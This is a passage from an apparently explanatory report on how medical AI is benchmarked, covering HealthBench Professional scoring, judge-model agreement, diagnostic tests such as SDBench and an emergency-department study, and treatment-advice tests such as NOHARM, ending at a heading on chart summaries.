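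Answers 2 and 3 have the same score, though no doctor would consider them equal. Answer 3 is more thorough than Answer 2, which is brief and safe, but it offers losartan as a second option. Larger penalties would separate their scores, but enough merits could still offset a dangerous mistake, just as good results on some tasks can offset bad results on others in an average. It is safer to set a separate limit on the share of answers that trigger a serious negative criterion.

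As Answer 3 also shows, long answers tend to score well because they have more chances to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a correction for this on HealthBench Professional. The correction subtracts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8.

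Correcting scores for answer length can change which model is ahead. On the original HealthBench, released in 2025, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the correction and lost by 56.5 to 58.3 after it. Astra's answers were about a quarter shorter. One fixed rate is also a crude rule for three different uses. A doctor between patients may want 500 characters, while someone reviewing the evidence for a new treatment may want 4,000. A team that has written a specification can set its own length limit for each use.

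### HealthBench Professional scores and the physician baseline

| Who wrote the answers | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April 2026 |
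| Physicians | 43.7 | April 2026 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 | April 2026 |

The September figures come from OpenAI's system card, which the company corrected on 22 September after finding that it had set up the Astra test incorrectly. The April figures come from The Decoder. Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the standard error of a score on the 525 cases at about 2.3 points, so a result could easily be off by four or five points just because of which cases were chosen. The gaps between GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are too small to rank those models reliably.

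The system card reports one number for all three uses, which has the same drawback as MedHELM's overall average. Because the cases are public, a hospital can score each use separately, but the uncertainty will be considerably larger with the 525 cases split three ways.

Small differences in how people run the test also affect scores. In 115 of the 525 conversations, the clinician makes a follow-up request, such as asking for a table of permitted foods after an explanation of a diet. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that a commonly used test program sent their system only the last message, so it had to write the table without knowing the subject. Sending the whole conversation raised the overall score by five or six points. Nearly all of that increase came from those 115 conversations, where the average gain must have been more than 20 points.

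The physicians' score of 43.7 is a baseline for people doing the same task, with unlimited time and internet access. It shows that their written replies met fewer of the criteria than the models' replies did, not that models are better doctors. A doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows, which lowers the score on a rubric that rewards completeness. The baseline helps in interpreting the scale, since it suggests that even a careful human reply falls far short of 100. It's less useful as the alternative in a use specification, because a clinician without the chatbot would usually look something up or phone a specialist, and few have a colleague with unlimited time to write them a reply.

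OpenAI has also tried a baseline that doesn't depend on a rubric. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote replies to health conversations, and a separate panel compared these with models' replies, 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. The conversations were typical of those the public has, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of models' advice to clinicians.

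Other baselines have given different results. *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark built from online consultations that include images, found that physicians who had time to deliberate scored higher than the strongest model on a subset of its cases. Buckley and colleagues point out that a baseline depends on whether the doctors are average or expert, and generalists or specialists. A benchmark should therefore report who its physicians were and what they were asked to produce.

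### How it differs from the first HealthBench

The first HealthBench is larger and broader, with 5,000 conversations, including many of the kind patients have with chatbots. It also uses physicians' rubrics. OpenAI published two smaller sets with it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult cases, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only the most thoroughly validated criteria.

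OpenAI now believes that the first HealthBench is close to its noise ceiling, the point where most of the remaining lost marks come from inconsistent grading and disputed criteria rather than bad answers. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, length-adjusted scores rose by only 1.8 points on the first HealthBench, compared with 12.9 on HealthBench Professional. The company also says that gains on the newer test predict gains on its internal evaluations much better, but outsiders can't check this claim. A ceiling near 58 out of 100 would be surprisingly low. Scores on HealthBench Hard were still rising, from 31.5 to 36.6 over the same period, so the older test may have more room to measure progress than OpenAI suggests.

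### The maker of the product wrote the test

OpenAI wrote the test, sells a product that the test favours, and uses its own model as the judge. The company responds that its models also rank at the top of independent evaluations such as MedHELM, and that anyone can inspect the cases. Both points are reasonable. TietAI's result is also some evidence against bias, since OpenAI's judge gave the higher score to a system built on a competitor's models, even if practice on the cases contributed to that score.

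The people who decide what counts as a good reply in the rubric also help decide what OpenAI trains its models to write, a subtler influence that is harder to rule out. OpenAI says it uses physicians' feedback on more than 700,000 example responses for both its rubrics and its product improvements. Even if no one cheats, its models may therefore come to fit the rubric better than competitors' models do. A hospital can test for this by asking its own clinicians to write rubrics for a few dozen cases and checking whether the models' ranking stays the same.

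For many hospitals, the most serious gap in HealthBench Professional is that it leaves out work inside the health record, such as the summaries and chart searches that made up most of the use in the Stanford and Brussels logs. Other benchmarks try to cover this work. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which tests a model in a simulated record system on 100 cases from 21 specialties. The model has to find information, carry out actions such as placing an order, and document what it did. The cases contain 670 checkpoints in total, and a model gets credit for a case only if it passes every checkpoint in that case.

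All-or-nothing scoring, which requires a model to pass every checkpoint in a case, gives very different scores from a rubric that awards partial credit. With about 6.7 checkpoints per case, a model that passed each one 90% of the time, independently, would complete only about half the cases. All-or-nothing scoring suits tasks where one missed step spoils the result, such as ordering a drug, while partial credit is better for suggestions that a doctor will choose from.

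Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reports a similar test on long medical records, based on the work of insurance claims reviewers. An answer passes if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43.9%. The highest scores were 98.9% for accuracy alone and 64.8% for completeness, so the models mostly failed by leaving things out. A chat benchmark in which the clinician supplies the facts would hardly reveal that weakness.

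### Judge models and measures of agreement

Physicians are slow and expensive graders. A benchmark with 525 cases and ten criteria per case would need 5,250 decisions for every model, and again for every update. Judge models make these decisions in minutes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used them. In the studies that checked, agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. Judge models may also favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, the first answer of a pair, or answers from related models. A team can reduce these errors by shuffling the order of answers, hiding which model wrote each one, and repeating the grading.

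Before relying on a judge, a team has to compare it with physicians who grade the same answers. The percentage of decisions on which they agree can make a poor judge look good. *MAM-AI* (2026), a project to build a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 decisions that physicians had made for the first HealthBench. The physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answers "met" would agree with them 77% of the time.

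Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that always answers "met" gets 0. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians graded the same answers and agreed on 75.6% of criteria. Chance would have given about 50%, so kappa was (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.51. The physicians' total scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

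Ratings on a scale need another measure of agreement, such as an intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings differ between answers with how much they differ between people rating the same answer. It is 1 if everyone gives each answer the same rating, and near 0 if two ratings of one answer are no more alike than ratings of two different answers. MedHELM reports a correlation of 0.47 between its judge models and clinicians, and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. The judges agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. Neither figure is high, and the difference of 0.04 is not evidence that the judges grade better than people. Both figures may be low partly because most answers were good. If nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, the answers differ little from one another, which lowers the correlation.

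This modest level of agreement is enough for some purposes. If a judge's ratings are typically off by one point out of five, too high as often as too low, the errors mostly cancel over 400 answers, and the average will usually be within 0.1 of the right value. A team can then trust a large gap between two models. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. If the judge rates long answers half a point too high, the average over 400 long answers will also be half a point too high, and the model that writes longer answers will gain an unfair lead.

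Modest agreement is not enough to decide whether a particular answer is safe, or whether a model meets the minimum score for a task where a mistake could kill someone. For those decisions, clinicians should read every answer in which the judge found a serious error and a random sample of the rest.

Evidence is mixed on how much the choice of judge matters. OpenAI's check for the first HealthBench used 60,896 graded examples, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of seven themes. In *MedRealMM*, three judges from different companies gave average scores within 3% of one another. But in *MAM-AI*'s comparison, GPT-5 marked criteria as met almost 19 points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models were too lenient. TietAI's system scored 66.0 on HealthBench Professional with Gemini 2.5 Pro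 as the judge and 58.5 with GPT-5. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, so scores from different judges don't belong in the same ranking.

AI judges need to be checked against human judgments even when they agree with each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased agreement among judges but did not bring them closer to humans.

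### When a judge can stand in for physicians

The most detailed evidence comes from GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection that Buckley and colleagues assembled from seven earlier studies. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The team asked eight language models to grade the answers using the published rubrics. It also trained its own judge, PrecepTron, by adjusting a medium-sized open model on a small number of physicians' scores.

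The table gives the percentage of scores from three leading models and PrecepTron that agreed with the physicians' score. Two scores agreed if they differed by at most one point on the five-point diagnosis scale used for the journal puzzles and emergency patients, or by at most 10% of full marks for the rest.

| What the answers contained | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
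|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for journal puzzles | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Diagnoses for emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

None of the off-the-shelf models matched the physicians on all five tasks. Much of the disagreement on diagnostic reasoning arose because the models marked more strictly. The physicians gave 74% of full marks on average, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A judge that was always 15 points too strict would still rank models correctly, but strictness varied by task. Claude was the harshest of the three leading models on the journal puzzles and the most lenient on the emergency patients, so a correction worked out on one task would make scores less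 accurate on another. The team found no sign that the three models systematically favoured their own answers. This matters for OpenAI's benchmark, HealthBench Professional, but the team didn't test it there.

PrecepTron equalled or beat the physicians' figure on three of the five tasks, after training on 2 to 46 cases per task. On diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored answers from just two cases raised its agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting scored examples in the prompt was less reliable than training, and on consultation notes it lowered the untrained model's agreement from 76% to 67%.

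The comparison makes all the judges look somewhat better than they are. Where several physicians had scored an answer, the judges were compared with the physicians' agreed or average score, while individual physicians were compared with one another. An average varies less than one person's score, so a judge can match the physicians' figure and still grade slightly worse than a typical physician. The diagnostic-reasoning result also rests on only four test cases. On the emergency patients, training raised percentage agreement but lowered chance-corrected agreement from 0.68 to 0.60.

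PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without any new human grading. This is good evidence that a small model can learn how a particular panel grades. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show the panel was right, because the judge was trained on the same panels' scores. The choice of panel also matters. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared three judges with two groups of doctors, one mostly trainees and the other almost entirely senior. All three judges agreed less with the senior group, including the one trained on physicians' decisions, which otherwise did best. A hospital that wants its judge to grade like a consultant should have consultants score the training examples.

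Validation of a judge on another team's task doesn't carry over to a new one. For a new task, Buckley and colleagues recommend that physicians first score 50 to 100 answers from a handful of cases, with at least two physicians scoring each answer. The set should include poor answers because a judge learns little about recognising mistakes from good answers alone. The team then tests the judge on unseen cases and trains it if it agrees with the physicians less than they agree with each other.

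That takes two physicians only a few days, but it leaves a small sample for the final check. If a judge agrees with the physicians on 85% of 80 answers, the true figure could be about 77% to 93%, and the range is wider still when many answers come from the same case. The physicians' scores are worth keeping after the check because companies update and withdraw models. A hospital that has to change its judge can have the new one grade the same answers to see whether it is stricter.

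## Testing AI that suggests diagnoses and treatments

Later results usually show what disease a patient had, so testers can check the model's diagnosis against them. Treatment suggestions are harder to grade. A patient with high blood pressure, for example, may do equally well on several drugs, so the test has to accept more than one answer. It also has to separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. For both diagnosis and treatment, the simplest test runs the model without a doctor to correct it.

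### Measures of a correct diagnosis

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis is right. Top-k accuracy counts a case as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere among the first *k* suggestions, often three or ten. The Bond score gives partial credit to a whole list. A list scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis, 4 if it contains something very close, 3 for a related condition that might have helped, 2 for a related one that probably wouldn't, and 0 if nothing comes close. (There is no score of 1.)

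The same answers can look mediocre or nearly perfect depending on the measure. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview on 143 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model, released by OpenAI in September 2024, was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Its first diagnosis was right in 52% of cases, and its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3%. Counting suggestions that were helpful or very close raises the figure to 97.9%.

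Top-1 accuracy is too strict for a tool that helps a doctor brainstorm, because a correct third suggestion is still useful. Top-k accuracy and the Bond score are too lenient, because longer lists have more chances to be right and the order doesn't matter. For one patient with an *Erysipelothrix* infection, the model listed anthrax first and the correct infection third, and the list got a Bond score of 5. A doctor who read the whole list would have seen the correct diagnosis, but one who read only the first suggestion would have started with anthrax.

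All three measures also ignore how dangerous a miss is, so a missed heart attack counts the same as a missed harmless rash. Brodeur and colleagues examined this separately, using 18 teaching cases for which physicians had listed the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. The model's list typically included 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. With only 18 cases, a real difference could easily go undetected. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a model with higher average accuracy will also miss fewer dangerous conditions.

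### Revealing the findings in a fixed order

Exam questions and puzzles in medical journals supply findings that a doctor would have to gather. Staged tests withhold some of these findings at first, and the simplest staged tests reveal them in a fixed order.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases. The models first chose possible diagnoses from a list, then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment as they received more findings. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

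The 80% failure rate overstates the models' weakness in differential diagnosis. A model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of ten conditions correctly 85% of the time, independently, would still fail 80% of such questions. On the study's accuracy measure, which apparently gives partial credit, the models scored only about eight points lower on differential diagnosis than on choosing tests, which is a real but much smaller weakness. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, so some models were not at their best.

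The PrIME-LLM score is the area of a five-cornered chart, with one corner for a model's score on each type of question. It spreads the models out more than plain accuracy does, mainly because calculating an area multiplies scores together. A model that scores 0.9 on every type gets 0.81, and one that scores 0.8 gets 0.64. PrIME-LLM and accuracy rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so a hospital would learn more from the five separate scores.

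### Making the model ask

When a model receives case information in a fixed order, it doesn't have to decide what to ask. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents SDBench, a test that requires the model to make that decision. Microsoft built it from 304 New England Journal of Medicine cases. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request, so "blood work" is too vague. A judge model then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

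The team also adds up what the investigation would cost at one American health system's prices, plus $300 per visit.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | About $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

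MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system that makes one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who questions expensive tests. With a budget, it matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. MAI-DxO asked whether he had swallowed any hand sanitiser, and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

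An evaluation that doesn't include the prices of medical tests can miss this kind of waste. In the journal puzzles, two physicians judged that o1-preview had chosen the right next test in 87.5% of 136 cases, but their three-point scale did not separately deduct points for unnecessary tests. For one patient with low phosphate, the model's plan included the tests that led to the diagnosis, but also a whole-body MRI, genetic panels and possibly a bone biopsy.

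The physicians' 19.9% is a poor estimate of what doctors can do. All 21 were generalists who were given rare, difficult cases and barred from using search engines or any other online source. In practice they would have looked things up or referred many of these patients to a specialist. Giving the physicians only the 56 newest cases doesn't explain their gap with the AI systems, which tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

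SDBench has a more serious limitation for everyday use, which Nori and colleagues acknowledge. It includes no patients who are healthy or have minor illnesses, so it can't measure false alarms. A model could order needless tests for a rare disease in 10% of people with ordinary coughs without lowering its SDBench score. A hospital could add patients whose symptoms cleared up without treatment and count the tests the model orders for them.

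### How much accuracy models lose by asking

SDBench doesn't show how the same models would have done if given the full case. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with 1,000 New England Journal of Medicine cases, each based on a real patient. In one version the model reads the whole case, and in the other it gets a one-sentence referral and up to 50 turns to question a simulated patient and request examinations, tests and images. Every model was less accurate when it had to gather the findings itself. Models that asked more targeted questions did better, and weaker models closed much of the gap to the strongest ones when somebody made sure the right questions were asked.

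*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much accuracy a system loses when it has to ask for information. The system in the paper gathers the patient's basic details first, then uses its current list of possible diagnoses to choose the next question, much as a doctor would. On 4,421 interactive cases, it improved accuracy by 10.3% over a baseline, which closed 52.3% of the gap to a version with all the information. If the 10.3% means percentage points, the baseline had lost about 20 points by having to ask.

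Designers of these evaluations disagree about how to respond when a model orders a test that the real patient never had. Hx2Dx reports the result as unavailable. This keeps invented findings out of the case, but the SDBench team found in a pilot that the same response revealed which lines of inquiry were wrong. Their gatekeeper now invents a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including both real and invented results. They flagged eight as possible problems and found none that revealed the diagnosis. Inventing results therefore seems better for evaluating judgement, provided that someone checks a sample.

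The loss matters less when the doctor, rather than the model, gathers the findings. A doctor who uses the model to brainstorm after examining the patient doesn't need it to run the consultation, and most ChatEHR sessions at Stanford consisted of a single question. A long interactive test better suits a tool used to guide an investigation from the start. But doctors' descriptions leave things out, so a brainstorming test should include some cases with an important fact missing and give credit for asking about it.

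A test should also penalise a model that commits to a diagnosis too early. *Safe-Psych*, a psychiatry test described in *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), shows the model more and more of a case and lets it diagnose, ask for more information or decline to diagnose. Psychiatrists marked the earliest point at which they thought there was enough information, so the test can distinguish a lucky guess before that point from a justified diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues, who showed how often GPT-5 could guess a diagnosis from a case's opening words, also recommend giving credit for revising an answer as findings arrive. Models from 2025 often failed to revise their answers in this way, according to research by the neurology resident Liam McCoy described in ICT&health's *Study* (2025).

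### Real patients in an emergency department

Journal editors choose unusual cases and edit them for clarity. To get a more ordinary sample, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They compared o1, the full version of o1-preview, with two experienced internal medicine physicians. Each listed likely diagnoses at triage (when a nurse first assessed the patient), again after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and again on admission to a ward or intensive care.

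*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in more detail. The model and the physicians received the same text from the health record. A program cut every list of diagnoses to five and rewrote the abbreviations so that the style wouldn't reveal its source. Two other physicians, who had established each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including follow-up visits, scored the lists. They could rarely tell whether a list came from a person or a model.

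The table gives the number of patients, out of 76, whose list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage and two on admission. The differences were statistically significant at the first two points but not the third. This is good evidence that a model can match or beat doctors at suggesting diagnoses from the text of a real record. The model dates from December 2024, and current models are probably better.

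The task was easier than diagnosing a patient from scratch. The notes from the second and third points included the treating doctors' reasoning, and even the triage record had a presumptive diagnosis. The model and the physicians could both use these, so the comparison between them is fair, but 81.6% does not measure independent diagnosis. The sample also included only admitted patients, not those who went home with a minor illness, so the study, like SDBench, provides little evidence about false alarms.

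The physicians in the study also read about patients they couldn't see. Emergency doctors often need to decide who is in danger and what to do next before they settle on a diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the study tested second opinions, not decisions made in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the study doesn't show where the model fails. Its mistakes could be concentrated among older patients or people with unusual symptoms, but with 76 patients, a breakdown by group would be very rough.

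The study used only text, although many diagnoses depend on images. Yesil Science's *Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark built from 1,245 real orthopaedic and sports medicine cases. The best models scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions but only about 60% on open-ended tasks that combined text and images. Both the question format and the material changed, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the images. Some models also seemed to guess what an X-ray showed from the written notes. A tester can check for this by pairing the notes with a different patient's X-ray and seeing whether the answer changes.

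### What a model adds to the doctor's own list

A doctor who already has a list of possible diagnoses benefits only from what the model adds, which depends on how much the two lists overlap. The emergency study doesn't report how often o1 found a diagnosis that a physician had missed. At triage, the model was right for 51 patients and Physician 1 was right for 42. Together, their lists could have covered anywhere from 51 patients, if the model's 51 included all of the physician's 42, to all 76, if the two groups overlapped as little as possible.

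The invented example below shows how much the overlap can matter. In 100 cases, the doctor's list contains the right diagnosis 70 times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model lists the right diagnosis | 80 | 75 |
| Of these, cases the doctor also got right | 65 | 50 |
| Cases the doctor missed and the model got right | 15 | 25 |
| Cases covered by the doctor and model together | 85 | **95** |

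The last row is the doctor's total plus the model's total, minus the cases both get right. For model A this is 70 + 80 − 65 = 85, and for model B it is 70 + 75 − 50 = 95. Model A adds less because it tends to succeed on the cases the doctor finds easy. If its successes were independent of the doctor's, both would get about 56 cases right (70% of 80) instead of 65.

Only the 30 cases that the doctor missed determine which model adds more. Model A solves half of them and model B five-sixths, but with so few cases, either share could easily be off by 13 percentage points or more. A team would need about 330 cases to collect 100 missed diagnoses from doctors who are right 70% of the time. It could instead choose cases that doctors often miss, as long as it doesn't present the result as the benefit in everyday practice.

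The lists should be the same length, and the team should also count the wrong suggestions. If each model adds three new diagnoses per case, the doctor would have to consider 300 suggestions over 100 cases to gain 15 correct ones from model A or 25 from model B. The figure of 95 also assumes that the doctor recognises the right diagnosis when they see it, which only a test with doctors can check.

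A second doctor's list would also add diagnoses to the first doctor's. Brodeur and colleagues collected lists from two physicians for each patient, so they could compare how many diagnoses Physician 2 and o1 would each have added to Physician 1's list. That comparison would be more useful than the three separate scores to a hospital considering AI for second opinions.

### Why treatment answers are harder to mark

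Treatment questions are more common than diagnostic ones in the OpenEvidence log, but AI answers to them are harder to check against a health record. The record shows what happened to the patient on the treatment they received, not what would have happened on another.

The woman with the lisinopril cough could reasonably switch to amlodipine or to indapamide, a diuretic. A test that accepts only amlodipine, because her doctor chose it, would mark indapamide wrong. Treatment advice also has several parts, as in the earlier rubric for this patient, and an answer can get some right, leave one out and get another dangerously wrong.

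A model can also score well on treatment questions without using the details of each patient. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five cases about managing patients, and it earned a median of 89% of the marks, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary resources. These cases come from the same set on which GPT-5 earned most of the marks after reading only the opening words, so the 89% is weak evidence that o1-preview used the patients' details.

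### NOHARM

The most detailed test of treatment advice, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026), uses questions that doctors put to specialists. At Stanford, a primary care doctor can send a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist replies after reading the chart. The researchers selected 100 of these consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, from a collection of 4,356. They changed details to protect the patients, and specialists from several institutions checked the cases.

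To build the answer key, the team asked eight language models to suggest good and bad actions for each case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | If the model gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Should recommend | Severe harm from leaving it out |
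| 8 | Should recommend | Moderate harm from leaving it out |
| 7 | Should recommend | Mild harm from leaving it out |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | No harm counted |
| 3 | Should not recommend | Mild harm from doing it |
| 2 | Should not recommend | Moderate harm from doing it |
| 1 | Should not recommend | Severe harm from doing it |

The physicians could also mark actions as equivalent alternatives, so a model that names one of two suitable antibiotics doesn't lose points for leaving out the other. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A judge model matches each recommendation with the actions on the list, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

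The main score combines precision, the share of the model's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that it recommends. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a doctor asks about a 60-year-old man with iron-deficiency anaemia, and a good reply should include a colonoscopy to look for cancer (severe if omitted), iron tablets (moderate) and a warning that the tablets darken the stool (mild). If a model recommends the tablets and gives the warning but doesn't mention the colonoscopy, its precision is 1 because everything it recommends is appropriate. It has covered two of the three actions, but its weighted recall is only (8 + 1) ÷ (24 + 8 + 1), or 0.27.

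The combined score, called F1, is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Here it is 0.43. A simple average would be 0.64, which would overrate advice that could leave a cancer undiscovered.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The team also scored a reply that recommends nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. By this measure, even the worst system was better than no advice, though a doctor without AI would still recommend something.

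The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. In the Nature Medicine study described earlier, by contrast, general models beat two specialised tools on exam questions and in open-ended conversations. The studies may have tested different products or versions, but the results also fit the idea that exams are a poor way to choose a tool for consultations. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, which probably already have their own instructions. A hospital should therefore test each product with the instructions it will use in practice.

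Each case also had ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an unrelated illness in the patient's past. Every model did worse on the variants. Real charts are full of such details, so the models would probably do somewhat worse in practice than they did on the original 100 cases.

The harm rates don't predict how many patients would be harmed. The judge often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. Many of the omissions were advice to the patient or plans for follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. But because all three physicians had to agree, some serious errors were left out of the severe group. The cases also contained the information needed to answer, some of it added by the reviewers, so they didn't test whether a model would miss an allergy deep in the chart.

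### Scoring omissions separately from bad advice

A model can avoid giving bad advice by giving very little. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from wrong advice separately from harm from leaving out what the user needed. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for wrong advice, on a scale that goes up to 3, but 1.13 for omissions. Claude Opus scored 0.16 for wrong advice and 0.79 for omissions. A test that counted only wrong advice would have ranked these two models as the safest.

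If the test only penalised omissions, a model could score well by answering everything. The test therefore includes cases in which caution is correct, such as a request for an exact insulin dose without the information needed to calculate it. Any test of treatment advice should include some cases like this.

When the same tool suggests diagnoses and treatments, its treatment advice also needs a separate score. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated online consultations with patients. After a model proposes drugs, a program checks them for conflicts with the patient's other conditions and medicines, and for serious dosing errors. Models that named the right disease often recommended drugs with safety problems. Most models had even more trouble when they had to change the plan because the patient asked a follow-up question or mentioned a new constraint.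 Clinicians also add information late, so a tester could ask what should replace lisinopril, wait for the answer, and then mention the patient's rash from losartan. A good model would withdraw losartan if it had suggested it, and would otherwise keep its advice.

### Errors that the reader is unlikely to notice

Many of the questions in the OpenEvidence study were outside the asker's specialty. People are less able to judge answers about an unfamiliar field, so the risk depends on whether they notice the model's errors as well as on how many it makes.

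In one NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, because guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction that severe. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with protective drugs, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. Gemini's plan is more dangerous, but its precautions make it look careful. An oncologist would probably object to it, but a family doctor might not.

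Omissions are even harder to notice, because they give the doctor nothing to question. A doctor who doesn't know that the man with anaemia needs a colonoscopy will see only correct advice about iron tablets. Wu and colleagues consider this the main danger in their results, because accurate answers lead doctors to trust a tool and an incomplete answer can look complete.

Ordinary test cases, written and marked by specialists, show whether the AI made an error but not whether the user would have caught it. The invented example below shows how this limitation could mislead a hospital.

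| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 100 answers | 10 | 6 |
| Errors the doctors notice | 8 | 1 |
| Errors that could reach a patient | **2** | 5 |

Model C is safer for these doctors, even though model D makes fewer errors. To find out which errors go unnoticed, a team can take questions from its usage log that fall outside the asker's specialty and have a specialist write the answer key. It can then plant typical mistakes in some answers and see which ones doctors from the asker's own field miss, as in the usability test suggested earlier for chart summaries. The team can base new test cases on the errors that most of these doctors miss, and should deduct more marks for repeating them than for making obvious errors.

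## Testing AI that summarises patient charts

A chart summary is easier to mark than treatment advice in one respect, because a tester can compare it with the chart. But according to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), one in five patients arrives at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby-Dick* (206,000 words), and a useful summary can be only a few hundred words long. A tester therefore has to check that the chart supports each statement and that the summary includes what its reader needs. Software can now do much of the first check, but the second is harder because it depends on who will read the summary and why.

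### Why a summary has no single right answer

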